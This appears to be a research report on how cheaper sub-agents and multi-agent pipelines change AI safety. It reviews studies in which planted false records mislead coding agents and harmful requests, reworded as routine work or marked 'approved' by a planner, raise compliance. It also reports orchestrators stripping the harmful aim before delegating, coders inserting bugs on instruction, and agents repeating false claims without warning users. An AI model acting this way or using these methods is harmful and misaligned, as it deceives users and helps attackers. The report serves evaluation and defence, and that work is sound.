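Most of the experiments so far involved no attempt to mislead the agents, but Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted false records in a store of files and asked coding agents questions about the files. One type of false record fooled Claude Opus 5 in 1 of 180 runs when Opus read the files itself. When the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 read them and reported back to Opus, the system gave the false answer in 20 runs. With a larger set of false records, using Haiku as the reader raised the number from 1 to 75.

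Uber similarly uses a cheaper model for its sub-agents by default. A company that tested only Opus on these files would have thought its system was safe.

### A file store with false records in it

The 180 questions are about invented people and events, so a model can't answer them from its training data. Each question offers two names as answers, and both appear in the passage. In one passage, Kessa Lorn designed the Velra compact and Kessa Cole surveyed a nearby road, and the question is who designed the compact. The genuine record always stays in the store, so an agent can find the right answer if it identifies that record.

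Some of the false records support the wrong answer by claiming an expert's authority, some look like official corrections, and others repeat the answer across several documents. In the simplest version, the store holds one false record and 12 genuine ones. A combined version uses all three approaches across five documents in a store of 35 files. Almost all the false records share the same two signs of forgery, a dating anomaly and missing provenance, which a careful reader can notice by comparing them with the genuine records.

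Wang and Mannby compared an orchestrator that searches the store itself with one that has to send a sub-agent and answer from the sub-agent's report. In Claude Code, they enforced delegation by removing the orchestrator's file tools, so it could only start sub-agents. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has no setting for this, so they told the orchestrator to delegate and checked each run. The Codex orchestrator was GPT-5.6 Sol and its cheaper sub-agent was GPT-5.6 Terra. Wang and Mannby also wrote a simple harness of about 200 lines to try more pairs of models.

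They counted an error only if the agent answered the question correctly when the store had no false records and then gave the false answer when it did. This excludes questions the agent would have got wrong anyway.

### Results with and without a cheaper reader

The table shows the number of errors in 180 runs.

| Product and false record | Strong model alone | Cheaper model alone | Strong model with cheaper reader | Strong model with equally strong reader |
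|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, claimed authority | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, claimed authority | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Both products became much easier to mislead when a cheaper model read the files. With the combined records, the Claude Code system gave the false answer in 42% of runs, although the model writing the answer almost never did so when it read the files itself.

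The effect of repeated false records was larger in Wang and Mannby's harness. Five pairings of a strong orchestrator with a weaker reader made 553 errors in 900 runs, while three pairings of a model with a copy of itself made 11 in 540. With GPT-4o mini as the reader, Claude Opus 4.6 made 98 errors and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 97, so changing the orchestrator made almost no difference. Some of the weaker readers are very old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the 61% error rate with weaker readers is a poor estimate for a swap today. But GPT-5.5 still made 92 errors in 180 runs with GPT-5-nano as its reader, compared with 6 when paired with a copy of itself.

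Three smaller tests used an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive. The orchestrators made no errors in 59 runs when they read the files themselves, but 32 errors in 60 runs when they delegated the reading. The attack did not carry over to a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a single search. This is reassuring for companies that use coding agents only on code, although Wang and Mannby give no figures for the repository test.

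### What the controls rule out

Delegation might cause errors even without a false record, for instance if the sub-agent mixed up two similar names. To check this, Wang and Mannby had the orchestrators delegate reading from a store that held only genuine records. Neither product made an error on any of the 180 questions.

The reader's ability matters, and the handover alone does not explain the errors. Runs with an equally strong reader produced at most one error in 180 in the two products, so it is unlikely that any sub-agent, however capable, would lose the signs of forgery when condensing the files into a report.

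The wording of the task also differs between the two arrangements. An orchestrator that reads the store itself has to choose between two names, but when it delegates, it usually asks the sub-agent to summarise what the store says. Wang and Mannby ran a control that gave the sub-agent the original question word for word, but they could do this only in their own harness, and the paper doesn't give the result. The wording can't be the whole cause, because the equally strong readers also received the orchestrator's own wording and made almost no errors. It may still contribute, because a cheaper model might depend more on a precise assignment.

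Models also accepted the same false report, word for word, more often when it came back as a sub-agent's result (102 of 120 runs) than when it came as a message from a fellow agent (18 of 39). Orchestrators seem to trust work more when they commissioned it.

### What the summary leaves out

Claude Code makes the sub-agent's report available, so Wang and Mannby could see what reached the orchestrator. With the combined records, Opus mentioned the missing provenance in all 180 runs when it read the files itself. Haiku mentioned it in its reports in only 96 of 180 runs. The system gave the false answer in 22% of those runs (21 of 96) and in 64% of the runs where Haiku left it out (54 of 84).

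Omissions in Haiku's reports explain only some of the errors. With the record that claimed authority, the error rate was 7% in the 55 runs where Haiku's report mentioned the missing provenance and 13% in the 125 where it didn't, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment also didn't control what Haiku put in its reports, so Haiku may have mentioned the problem mostly in runs where it had already understood the files better. Opus sometimes gave the false answer even when the report included the warning sign, so the orchestrator also contributed to the errors.

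A summary can lose the evidence that a claim is poorly sourced, even when the same model writes and reads the summary. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave models sets of web pages that all repeated one claim from a single weak source, such as an anonymous guess. When asked directly about the sourcing, GPT-4o recognised the weakness in 97 of 100 cases. When it wrote a briefing on the pages and then answered a question from the briefing alone, it presented the claim as established in 76 of the 100 cases. That number fell to 3 when GPT-4o's own judgement of the source was attached as a separate label.

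GPT-4o had identified the problem, but its prose did not convey this in a way that affected the answer. A company could therefore lose evidence between agents even without swapping models. A cheaper reader makes this worse because it misses more of the problems. GPT-4o mini, for example, identified only 23 of the 100 weak sources, so attaching its own label still left 73 wrong answers.

Codex sub-agents also return summaries. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Subagents* recommends summaries over raw output because clutter can make the main conversation less reliable. But the signs of forgery in these files are small details that a summary can easily omit.

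The orchestrator also checks less when it delegates. With the combined records, Opus averaged 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it read the store itself and 3.2 when it used Haiku. Wang and Mannby hypothesize that delegation takes away the occasion to compare records. Some of the drop comes from their set-up, because the delegating orchestrator had no file tools and could check a report only by sending another sub-agent. In ordinary use Opus would keep those tools, but the experiment can't show how often it would use them.

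### How an error passes down a chain

Wang and Mannby also simulated a chain of three agents. An attacker argued with a worker, the worker wrote a report of its conclusion, and an aggregator answered the question from that report alone. They tested five aggregators, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. With no attacker, the aggregators made no errors in 780 runs. When the attacker had fooled the worker, they repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 runs.

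This near-total failure shows that a stronger model at the end of a chain can't make up for evidence it never receives. The report favoured one of two names, and the aggregator had no record to compare it with, so even a perfect reasoner would probably have repeated the error. The result therefore reveals little about the aggregators' judgement.

Models repeat fewer of a sub-agent's false claims when they already know something about the subject. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 14 models summarise papers and novels using a sub-agent's five-sentence summary of each. The researchers replaced one main claim in each of the sub-agent's summaries with a false one. For example, they changed the summary of a famous paper that introduced a design based on a technique called attention to say that the design used a different technique. The models repeated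 the false claims in 40.1% of cases on average. The rate was higher for papers published after the models' training than for earlier ones.

On questions about long documents, the average rose to 94.7%. Companies mostly use sub-agents on internal files that no model has seen in training, so their rates are probably closer to 94.7% than to 40%. Yang and colleagues also found that agents rarely warned the user, even when they had questioned the sub-agent's claim or stated the correct one in their written reasoning.

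A final check doesn't help much if the checker also lacks the source. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) examined a chain of agents doing financial analysis, each of which saw only the previous agent's text. Without a check, 60.7% of the errors survived to the end, compared with 58.4% with a final check. By then, the earlier agents had turned checkable figures into confident prose, and the checker could no longer test them.

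### Giving the final agent the original record

When Wang and Mannby gave the five aggregators the original record along with the worker's report, none made a mistake in 780 runs, although the attacker fooled the workers as often as before. In a related simulation, an agent posing as an expert argued for the wrong answer and cited a source. Haiku 4.5 accepted the wrong answer 112 out of 180 times when it could no longer see the original passage, but never when it could. Of 13 models, only GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the wrong answer with the passage in view.

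They also tested three remedies in a commercial harness, with 40 runs each. Without a remedy, the system gave the false answer 15 times. It did so 3 times when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, once when a check came with a warning that the store might be unreliable, and never when the orchestrator had to read the record itself. These are too few runs to rank the remedies. Even zero errors in 40 runs is compatible with a true error rate of almost 9%.

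All three should cost much less than going back to a strong reader for everything. A quotation adds perhaps a few hundred tokens, and a warning adds a sentence. Opening one record is also cheap if the orchestrator can identify which one to open. In this study each question concerned one known fact, so the orchestrator had something specific to look for. In the specification check, however, if the security sub-agent doesn't report the password-reset flaw, the orchestrator has no quotation to request or passage to open.

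A warning could also make agents reject genuine corrections, but Wang and Mannby don't report testing this. Experiments by Jiao and colleagues give some idea of the risk. When they required each briefing to state how the claim was supported, the four models tested accepted none of 400 weakly sourced claims, but only 344 of 384 well-supported ones (90%). When a fixed label from a stronger model replaced the free prose, the models accepted all 384 well-supported claims and still none of the weak ones.

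The label has to be right, though. In another test, Jiao and colleagues deliberately used a poor model to assign the labels, and models given a wrong label followed it in 159 of 164 cases. Their results support spending more on the agent that judges the sources and less on the agents that write from its findings. Many companies do the reverse, using a cheap model to read and an expensive one to write.

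Another agent's answer can still mislead the final agent when it has access to the source. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave agents enough evidence to answer questions and write database queries correctly, then showed them another agent's answer. Of the 2,667 cases in which an agent had been right by itself, it became wrong after seeing that answer in 297 (11.1%). The rate reached 32% for one combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 reversals the researchers examined, the agent had copied the other agent's specific mistake.

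Telling the agent to put the evidence first did not reduce the reversals, and neither did letting it answer before it saw the other agent's message. General warnings helped a little. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the correct evidence and then adopted the other agent's conclusion anyway. A company can't just hide the messages either, because removing them lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points on tasks where the other agent was right.

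Wang and Mannby's perfect results probably differ from these because the tasks were different. In their task, the answer is in a sentence of the original record, so comparing it with the report is easy. Gong and colleagues used questions that mostly require combining several passages, or a database description that the agent has to turn into a query. Better models are a less likely explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, also made no errors once it had the record. Supplying the source should therefore help most when a cheap sub-agent looks up facts, and may help less when it has to draw conclusions from what it reads, as in a security review.

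### Testing the weakest-agent claim

Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. One way to check this is to see where the system's errors fall between those of the two models alone:

> position = (system − strong model alone) / (cheaper model alone − strong model alone)

A value of 0 means the system is as safe as the strong model, and 1 means it is as easy to mislead as the cheaper one. For the record that claimed authority, Claude Code scores (20 − 1) / (22 − 1) = 0.90 and Codex scores 44 / 58 = 0.76. For the combined records, Claude Code scores (75 − 1) / (136 − 1) = 0.55. The system made slightly more than half as many errors as Haiku alone on the combined records, so either Opus caught many of Haiku's mistakes or Haiku made fewer mistakes when asked to summarize than when asked to choose.

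The slogan is therefore too pessimistic about some systems, but it is a better guide than assuming that a strong orchestrator makes the system safe. In these three cases, the cheaper readers' solo scores revealed the danger, though they overstated it, while the solo scores of Opus and Sol gave almost no sign of it. A company that moves reading to a cheaper model could therefore learn a good deal, at little expense, by first trying the same false records on that model alone.

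That test would not show which questions the system will get wrong. Of the 20 errors that the Claude Code system made with the record that claimed authority, 15 were on questions that Haiku alone had answered correctly. Chance plays a large part in this. In Wang and Mannby's 3,652 pairs of repeated runs on the same question, the two results disagreed 13.0% of the time. Chance could therefore explain small gaps such as 20 against 22, but not a rise from 1 to 75.

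Other false records fooled the strong model by itself. The table shows the remaining results, again as errors in 180 runs.

| System and false record | Strong model alone | Strong model with cheaper reader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, correction | 31 | 128 |
| Claude Code, correction without signs of forgery | 175 | 173 |
| Codex, correction | 172 | 180 |
| Codex, correction without signs of forgery | 180 | 180 |
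| Codex, combined | 99 | 122 |
| Codex, repetition | 0 | 0 |
| Wang and Mannby's own harness, combined | 27 | 149 |

Wang and Mannby say in their abstract that the strong models made almost no errors in more than 1,000 runs, but that count covers only the cases in which those models did well. Across all eleven combinations of system and record, the strong models reading alone gave the false answer in 686 of 2,340 runs, or 29%. When a false record has no signs of forgery, even a careful reader can't detect it, so keeping the expensive model doesn't help. Repetition fooled neither arrangement in Codex, so the cheaper reader did no harm there. Delegation is dangerous mainly when a record is good enough to fool the cheaper model but not the stronger one.

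The weakest agent isn't always obvious, either. Sol alone fell for the correction in 172 runs, more than the 128 errors that Opus and Haiku made together. In a simulation with 18 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave up a correct answer every time they saw a forged document, but never when another agent only asserted the false answer. Llama 3.3 70B gave up its answer in 5% of cases with the document and 13% with the assertion. Models that respond best to evidence may therefore also be the most dependent on its source.

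The study also required every orchestrator in the second arrangement to delegate. If Opus could choose, it might read a store of 13 files itself, and the risk would arise less often. The error rates apply only to tasks where the orchestrator delegates and somebody has planted a false record.

How much this matters depends on how common such records are. For the record that claimed authority, the cheaper reader raised Claude Code's error rate by 19 in 180, or 10.6 percentage points. Suppose the cheaper reader saves $0.90 a task, as in the specification check, and one task in a thousand involves a false record of this type. The company then breaks even if each error costs about $8,500. If an attacker plants a record in every task, the break-even cost drops to $8.50 per error.

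### Default sub-agents in Claude Code and Codex

Wang and Mannby write that both products start a cheaper sub-agent by default. For Claude Code, this was out of date by the time they consulted the documentation in September 2026. In the week of 29 June, Anthropic had switched the Explore sub-agent from Haiku to the main conversation's model, capped at Opus. With Opus 5 as the main model, the default is therefore closer to the setup with an equally strong reader, in which Claude Code made no errors.

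Codex has also changed how it chooses models for sub-agents. In May, according to OpenAI, Codex could choose the model itself if the user had not set one, and it might pick a small model for quick scans. By September, sub-agents used the main agent's model unless a setting or a request named a different one. At most settings, Codex delegates only when the user or the project's instructions ask it to. At the highest setting, Ultra, ChatGPT's version of the system can delegate without being asked.

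The pairings in the study are still realistic, because both companies recommend cheaper models for this sort of work. Anthropic says one use of sub-agents is to control costs by sending tasks to models like Haiku. OpenAI recommends Terra for exploration, reading-heavy scans and reviews of large files, with short results returned to the main agent. Terra had this job when the Codex system made 44 errors. In OpenAI's example of a team of agents that reviews code changes, the agent that looks for security problems also runs on Terra.

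## Harmful requests passed from a planning model to an executing model

In Wang and Mannby's experiments, the users asked honest questions, and the harm came from false records that sub-agents had read. A pipeline's user can also ask for something harmful. A company considering a replacement model will probably check how often it refuses such requests when it works alone, but that rate may not predict how it behaves in a pipeline. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with only 8.9% of a set of openly harmful requests, the lowest rate of the four models in the study. When the experimenters reworded the requests as routine work and sent them through a planner running on Claude, Gemini complied with 38.9%. But some models complied less often in a pipeline than alone, and some small models did less damage than large ones.

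### Cheap and expensive models tested alone

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several Chinese open-weight models of the kind companies consider as cheaper replacements. Some of its tests measure agent hijacking, which CAISI describes as an attack that inserts malicious instructions into emails, websites or other data an agent will read.

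In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents on leading US models to follow planted instructions. With a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. One US model also did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek on average. By May 2026, however, the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026).

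The newest hijacking figures are for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the most effective of 31 public attacks for each scenario, and none of those attacks hijacked the model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models against a system that kept devising new attacks, but not as long as closed US models. According to NIST, Z.ai has since released a successor, GLM-5.3.

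GLM-5.2 refused less consistently. It refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused in ten tasks to develop working exploits where no malicious purpose was stated. Kimi K3, a later Chinese open-weight model, also helped with exploit development, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Part of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the US models may come from the US providers' filters. CAISI tested the US models with those filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A company that hosts an open-weight model itself would have to supply its own filters.

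Comparisons between models from the same provider are closer to most swaps, and their results are mixed. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 computer tasks in which ordinary instructions could lead to harm. Claude Opus 4.5 did something harmful in 48.0% of the tasks, and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 73.0%. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the cheaper model completed fewer harmful tasks. GPT-5.4 completed five of 44 harmful desktop tasks, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini completed two. GPT-5-mini also refused slightly more of them (39 against 35), so weaker skills don't fully explain its lower count, though differences this small could be chance.

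### Five ways to deliver a harmful request

A pipeline changes several things about a request at once. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these changes in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*. They wrote 30 harmful requests, involving acts such as fraud, data theft and sabotage, each with an openly harmful version and a version reworded as routine work. They then delivered the requests to an executing model in five ways, three times each.

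The planner was Claude Haiku 4.5, or GPT-4o mini when Claude Haiku was the executor. The executors had no tools, so the results show what they were willing to do or explain, not what they could have accomplished. The table shows how often each executor complied.

| Condition | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Open request, sent directly | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
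| B. Reworded request, sent directly | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| C. Planner's output for the reworded request, sent as an ordinary message | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| D. Planner's output for the open request, sent as approved work | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| E. Planner's output for the reworded request, sent as approved work | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

Three subtractions give the effects of rewording, of the planner and of approval:

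> rewording = B − A
>
> planner = C − B
>
> approval = E − C

For Gemini, these are 14.4, 4.5 and 11.1 points, which add up to the full 30-point rise. Rewording hid the harmful aim, the planner did not stop the request, and Gemini became even more likely to comply when its instructions said the planner had approved the work.

For GPT-4o mini, the total change was zero because rewording raised compliance by 21 points, the planner lowered it by 23, and approval raised it by 2. A company that compared only conditions A and E would conclude that the pipeline made no difference. It would miss that rewording made the executor much more likely to comply, an increase that the planner happened to offset.

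In the pipeline, Gemini still had the lowest compliance rate of the three executors that worked behind Claude, but its lead over GPT-4o mini fell from 34 points to 4. DeepSeek complied less often than GPT-4o mini when given the open requests directly but more often in the full pipeline, so a company choosing between those two by their solo results would have picked the less safe one for the pipeline.

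Paying for a more capable model did little to reduce compliance with reworded requests either. GPT-4o's compliance rate was 33.3% on the open requests, 10 percentage points lower than that of the cheaper GPT-4o mini, but 61.1% on the reworded ones, only 3 points lower.

### What the planner contributed

Liu and colleagues attribute the planner's protective effect on GPT-4o mini mostly to refusals. In 30 runs with open requests, the Claude planner refused 16 times, and GPT-4o mini complied in one of those runs. The planner wrote out steps in the other 14, and GPT-4o mini complied in 11 of them (79%), a higher rate than for reworded requests with no planner. However, the planner had probably refused the most blatant requests, so the rest may have been easier to accept anyway.

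The planner's refusals could account for at most about 9 points of the 23-point drop, because the drop occurred with reworded requests and the planner refused only 8.9% of those. The plans may also have contained cautions that made the executor more careful, or changed the task in some other way.

Liu and colleagues also ran pipelines with one model in both roles. Comparing these with the first set shows the effect of replacing only the planner. With Gemini as executor, replacing the Claude planner with Gemini raised compliance from 38.9% to 75.6%. With DeepSeek as executor, the rise in compliance from condition A to condition E grew from 21 to 41 points when DeepSeek also did the planning. Gemini had the best record of the four on open requests, yet as a planner it raised its own executor's compliance by 34 points. Testing the executor alone could not have revealed the effect of changing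 the planner, because the executor had stayed the same.

### The sentence that says the work is approved

The approval effect came from one sentence in the executor's instructions, which said that the planner had validated and approved the task. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with an instruction to evaluate the task independently, compliance with reworded requests fell from 60.0% to 13.3% for GPT-4o mini and to 23.3% for DeepSeek. This safeguard is easy to add, but they tested it only on harmful tasks, and it may also make executors refuse legitimate work.

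A sentence like this normally stays in place during a swap, but it lowered Claude Haiku's compliance by 17 points and raised Gemini's by 11. A company could have used the sentence safely with Claude for months and then found that it made the replacement model easier to misuse.

The exact figures are uncertain. None of the twelve separate effects in the first set of requests is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, although Gemini's total rise is. Liu and colleagues then added 84 requests adapted from other benchmarks. Over all 114 requests, rewording raised compliance by 16 points for GPT-4o mini and Gemini and by 24 for DeepSeek, and made no difference for Claude. But on the 84 added requests, Gemini's total rise in the pipeline was only 10 points, and DeepSeek's compliance fell slightly instead of rising.

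GPT-4o mini also did the scoring. Two other models judged a sample of the same answers and counted fewer as compliant, by 13 to 28 points depending on the executor. In a smaller sample judged by Claude, the effect of rewording on GPT-4o mini disappeared. The evidence that a pipeline can change a model's behaviour is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

### The same model in different arrangements

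Other experiments kept the model the same and changed only how the agents worked together. They show whether a model's behavior when tested alone predicts its behavior in a team, though they don't measure the effect of swapping models.

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 hazardous tasks. Each model worked alone and then in a pair, where one copy could delegate the task to the other. The table shows how often each model fully carried out the harmful tasks.

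| Model | Alone | In a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5 | 22.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% |

Qwen had the best safety record when models worked alone, but the second worst when they worked in pairs. Claude was safer in a pair than alone, mostly because the copy delegating the work refused 71% of the tasks outright.

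Unlike the single agents, however, the delegating copy in each pair also had instructions that put it under pressure to perform, for example by setting a deadline. Without that pressure, DeepSeek's rate in a pair fell to 46.9%, still well above its solo rate, and GPT-5's hardly changed. Ying and colleagues did not repeat this check with Qwen, so pressure may explain some of Qwen's increase.

GPT-5's result shows why a sub-agent's own refusals may not help. The copy of GPT-5 that delegated the work removed or rewrote the harmful purpose in 69% of the tasks and passed it on intact in only 2%. Ying and colleagues judged the work against the original aim, and by that standard the sub-agent still completed 37% of the tasks in full. A sub-agent has little reason to refuse an assignment that looks innocent. When a more permissive model did the delegating, GPT-5 as the sub-agent completed 61.2%.

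Safeguards did not carry over reliably between models either. Ying and colleagues told the delegating agent that it would be responsible for anything its sub-agent did. DeepSeek's rate fell from 77.6% to 22.4%, but GPT-5's rose from 36.7% to 53.1%. A company that added this warning for DeepSeek and then switched to GPT-5 might have got better results by removing it.

Hagag and colleagues tested more arrangements, again with one model in all the roles. On harmful web-browsing tasks, GPT-4o completed 10% when working alone and 38% when an orchestrator divided the work between two specialised sub-agents. On the 42 harmless tasks, the team did about as well as the single agent. Hagag and colleagues point out that it scored higher, 95.2% against 92.9%, but that is a difference of one task. A company that tested only capability on harmless tasks like these would have missed the increase in harmful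 tasks completed.

Hagag and colleagues think the sub-agents failed to refuse because each received only a fragment of the task, such as a page to open or a form to fill in. Results from the other arrangements fit this explanation fairly well. GPT-4o completed only 5% of the harmful tasks when the orchestrator passed a plan to a single executor, and 7% when four specialists each received the full goal and worked without an orchestrator.

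No arrangement of agents was safest on every type of task. GPT-4o completed 9.4% of requests for harmful code when it worked alone, and 42.5% in a chain where agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the program in turn. On browsing tasks, a chain was safer than the team with an orchestrator and four specialists.

In these browsing tests, a model's behavior alone was a better guide to its behavior in a multi-agent system than it was in Ying and colleagues' pairs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 completed at most 2% of the harmful tasks alone and at most 7% in any arrangement. GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and Llama 70B completed between 9% and 27% alone and reached 38% to 45% in their worst arrangements. GPT-5-mini, one of the safer three, is a cheap model. Qwen3-VL comes from the same family as the cheap helpers in Minitap's phone-control system. Favreau and colleagues did not test that system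 with harmful requests.

Even a model that rarely completes harmful tasks alone may complete more of them in a pipeline. GPT-5-mini completed 2 of the 44 desktop tasks alone, but 7 when four copies worked in a chain.

### Harmless instructions that lead to harm

The tasks in Ding and colleagues' benchmark, OS-BLIND, contain no harmful request to refuse. A user might ask an agent to deal with an email that turns out to be a phishing attempt, or to forward a document that contains passwords. The agent has to notice the danger while it works. Ding and colleagues counted a task as harmful if the agent did harm in any of three attempts, which makes the rates of harm higher than for single runs.

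They varied both the arrangement of the agents and the models. In their main multi-agent system, CoAct-1, an orchestrator gives subtasks to an operator that controls the mouse and keyboard. The table combines their results for all 300 tasks, with either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the small open-weight model UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the operator.

| Orchestrator | Sonnet as operator | UI-TARS as operator |
|---|---|---|
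| None | 73.0% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.7% | 92.3% |

Ding and colleagues emphasise the rise from 73.0% to 92.7%, but that comparison adds a second model as well as an orchestrator. The 90.7% for Sonnet in both roles better isolates the effect of adding an orchestrator. Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because the team could take up to 25 steps and Sonnet alone only 15, which gave the team more chances to do something harmful.

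A further test suggests that the subtasks themselves were an important cause. Ding and colleagues picked 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused alone but carried out in the team. They had Sonnet work alone again, but gave it the orchestrator's list of subtasks instead of the user's instruction. The share of tasks that ended in harm rose from 27.9% to 79.1%. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect from rewording, but here the orchestrator did the rewording and nobody intended to hide anything.

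Larger assignments helped a little. In a test with 80 tasks, the GPT-5 orchestrator refused 5 when it had to split the work into many tiny steps and 15 when it gave the operator the whole job at once. Writing out the whole job seems to make the danger easier to see. But small, precise assignments make cheap sub-agents practical, so a company may have to give up some of the savings to get this benefit.

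### Smaller models that do less damage

One swap in the table also made a system safer. With Sonnet as the orchestrator, replacing the Sonnet operator with UI-TARS lowered the share of harmful tasks carried out from 90.7% to 83.3%. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the solo results, which were 73.0% for Sonnet and 95.0% for UI-TARS. UI-TARS never refused a task when working alone, so its lower rate in the team probably reflects weaker skills rather than better judgement. With GPT-5 as the orchestrator, the same swap made almost no difference.

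McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, found a clearer effect of model size. They built a chain of agents that plan, write and review short programs, with the same model in every role. In half the runs, they told the coding agent to insert subtle bugs. In another version of the chain, the reviewer could send its report to a final agent, the fixer, which corrected the code. The table shows how many of 164 programming problems the chain solved with each of four sizes of Qwen 3.5.

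| Model size (parameters) | Honest coder, no fixer | Saboteur, no fixer | Saboteur, with fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 23.2% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| 4 billion | 84.1% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| 9 billion | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| 27 billion | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.0% |

Without a fixer, sabotage lowered the largest model's score by 53.7 points and the 4-billion-parameter model's by only 2.4. The larger model followed the malicious instruction more faithfully, just as it follows honest ones. If an attacker took over the coder in an unprotected chain, the 4-billion-parameter model would produce nearly twice as many working programs as the largest model.

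The fixer almost eliminated the damage. With the largest model and a fixer, the sabotaged chain solved just one problem fewer than the honest chain. Google's Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern less strongly. At 27 billion parameters, the fixer cut the loss from 23.8 points to 2.4.

The verifiers in TeamBench did much worse, approving about half of the failing work they judged. McAllister and colleagues used short programs, and a fixer could replace a faulty one with a standard solution. They expect bugs in large software projects to be harder to catch. Their saboteur did not adapt to the reviewer, and they used no model above 27 billion parameters.

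Because one model filled every role, the reviewer and fixer were always as capable as the saboteur. If a company moved only its reviewer and fixer to a small model, the large model writing the code could still carry out a malicious instruction well, but the agents meant to catch the bugs would be weaker. McAllister and colleagues did not test that combination.

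## Testing a replacement model inside the pipeline before it goes live

Results so far vary too much between systems for a company to predict the effect of its own swap from them, so it has to test the swap. Suppose the company with the specification check wants to move its security sub-agent, which reads the chapter on logging in, from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Haiku 5.5. The orchestrator, data sub-agent and verifier stay on Fable. Based on the earlier figures, the swap cuts the cost of a check from $2.42 to $1.52.

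Testing Haiku by itself would not be enough. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance* that agents pass work to each other in ordinary language, with no exact rules for what a message must contain. Agents that each pass their own tests can therefore still fail when they work together.

### Four systems to compare

The company needs results from four systems, all working on the same documents.

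| System | Reads the login chapter | Writes the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Old pipeline | Fable sub-agent | Fable orchestrator |
| New pipeline | Haiku sub-agent | Fable orchestrator |
| Haiku alone | Haiku | Haiku |
| Fable alone | Fable | Fable |

The decision to deploy the replacement depends mainly on how the new pipeline compares with the old one in testing. The two pipelines differ only in the model used for one role, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from the swap.

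Comparing the new pipeline with Haiku alone shows how much the other agents correct Haiku's output or make it worse. Wang and Mannby made this comparison, but the Llama pilots did not include it.

The old pipeline and Fable alone both use the same model for everything, so the difference between their results measures the effect of dividing the work. Testing Fable alone also shows whether the company needs a team of agents at all. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends keeping a single-agent version in every round of tests, because a newer model may make the team unnecessary. In one of Jarmak's evaluations, a plain agent scored higher than a version with extra retrieval tools, both overall and per dollar.

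If the new pipeline does worse, a few extra runs can help show why. For example, the company could give Haiku a precise assignment written by a person. If Haiku then finds the flaws it had missed, the orchestrator's assignments are part of the problem, and rewriting the orchestrator's instructions may be cheaper than going back to Fable.

### Four sets of documents

Each system should work through four kinds of material:

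- **Ordinary specifications with known flaws.** A failure is a flaw that does not reach the manager's final report.
- **Misleading specifications.** These contain the same flaws, plus text meant to hide them, such as a note that the security team has already approved the login chapter.
- **Harmful requests.** A user might ask for a flaw that would let them into customers' accounts unnoticed. The set needs openly harmful versions and versions reworded as routine work, since rewording alone raised compliance for several models in the previous section.
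- **Clean controls.** These are sound specifications, genuine approval notes, and harmless requests that look a little like harmful ones. Without them, a reader that reports a flaw in every chapter would get a perfect score.

Building the first two sets and the sound specifications from the same documents makes it easier to trace a change in the result to a single edit. Each specification then appears without a flaw, with a flaw, and with both the flaw and a misleading note.

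The harness should also record why a report is empty. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant in which the agent that reads papers returns one code when a paper does not contain the answer and another when it could not read the file.

### Checking that the new model did the work

Jarmak ran about 200 trials of a coding benchmark across four configurations to measure the effect of sub-agents. The logs showed that no sub-agent had started in any trial, so the results did not measure that effect.

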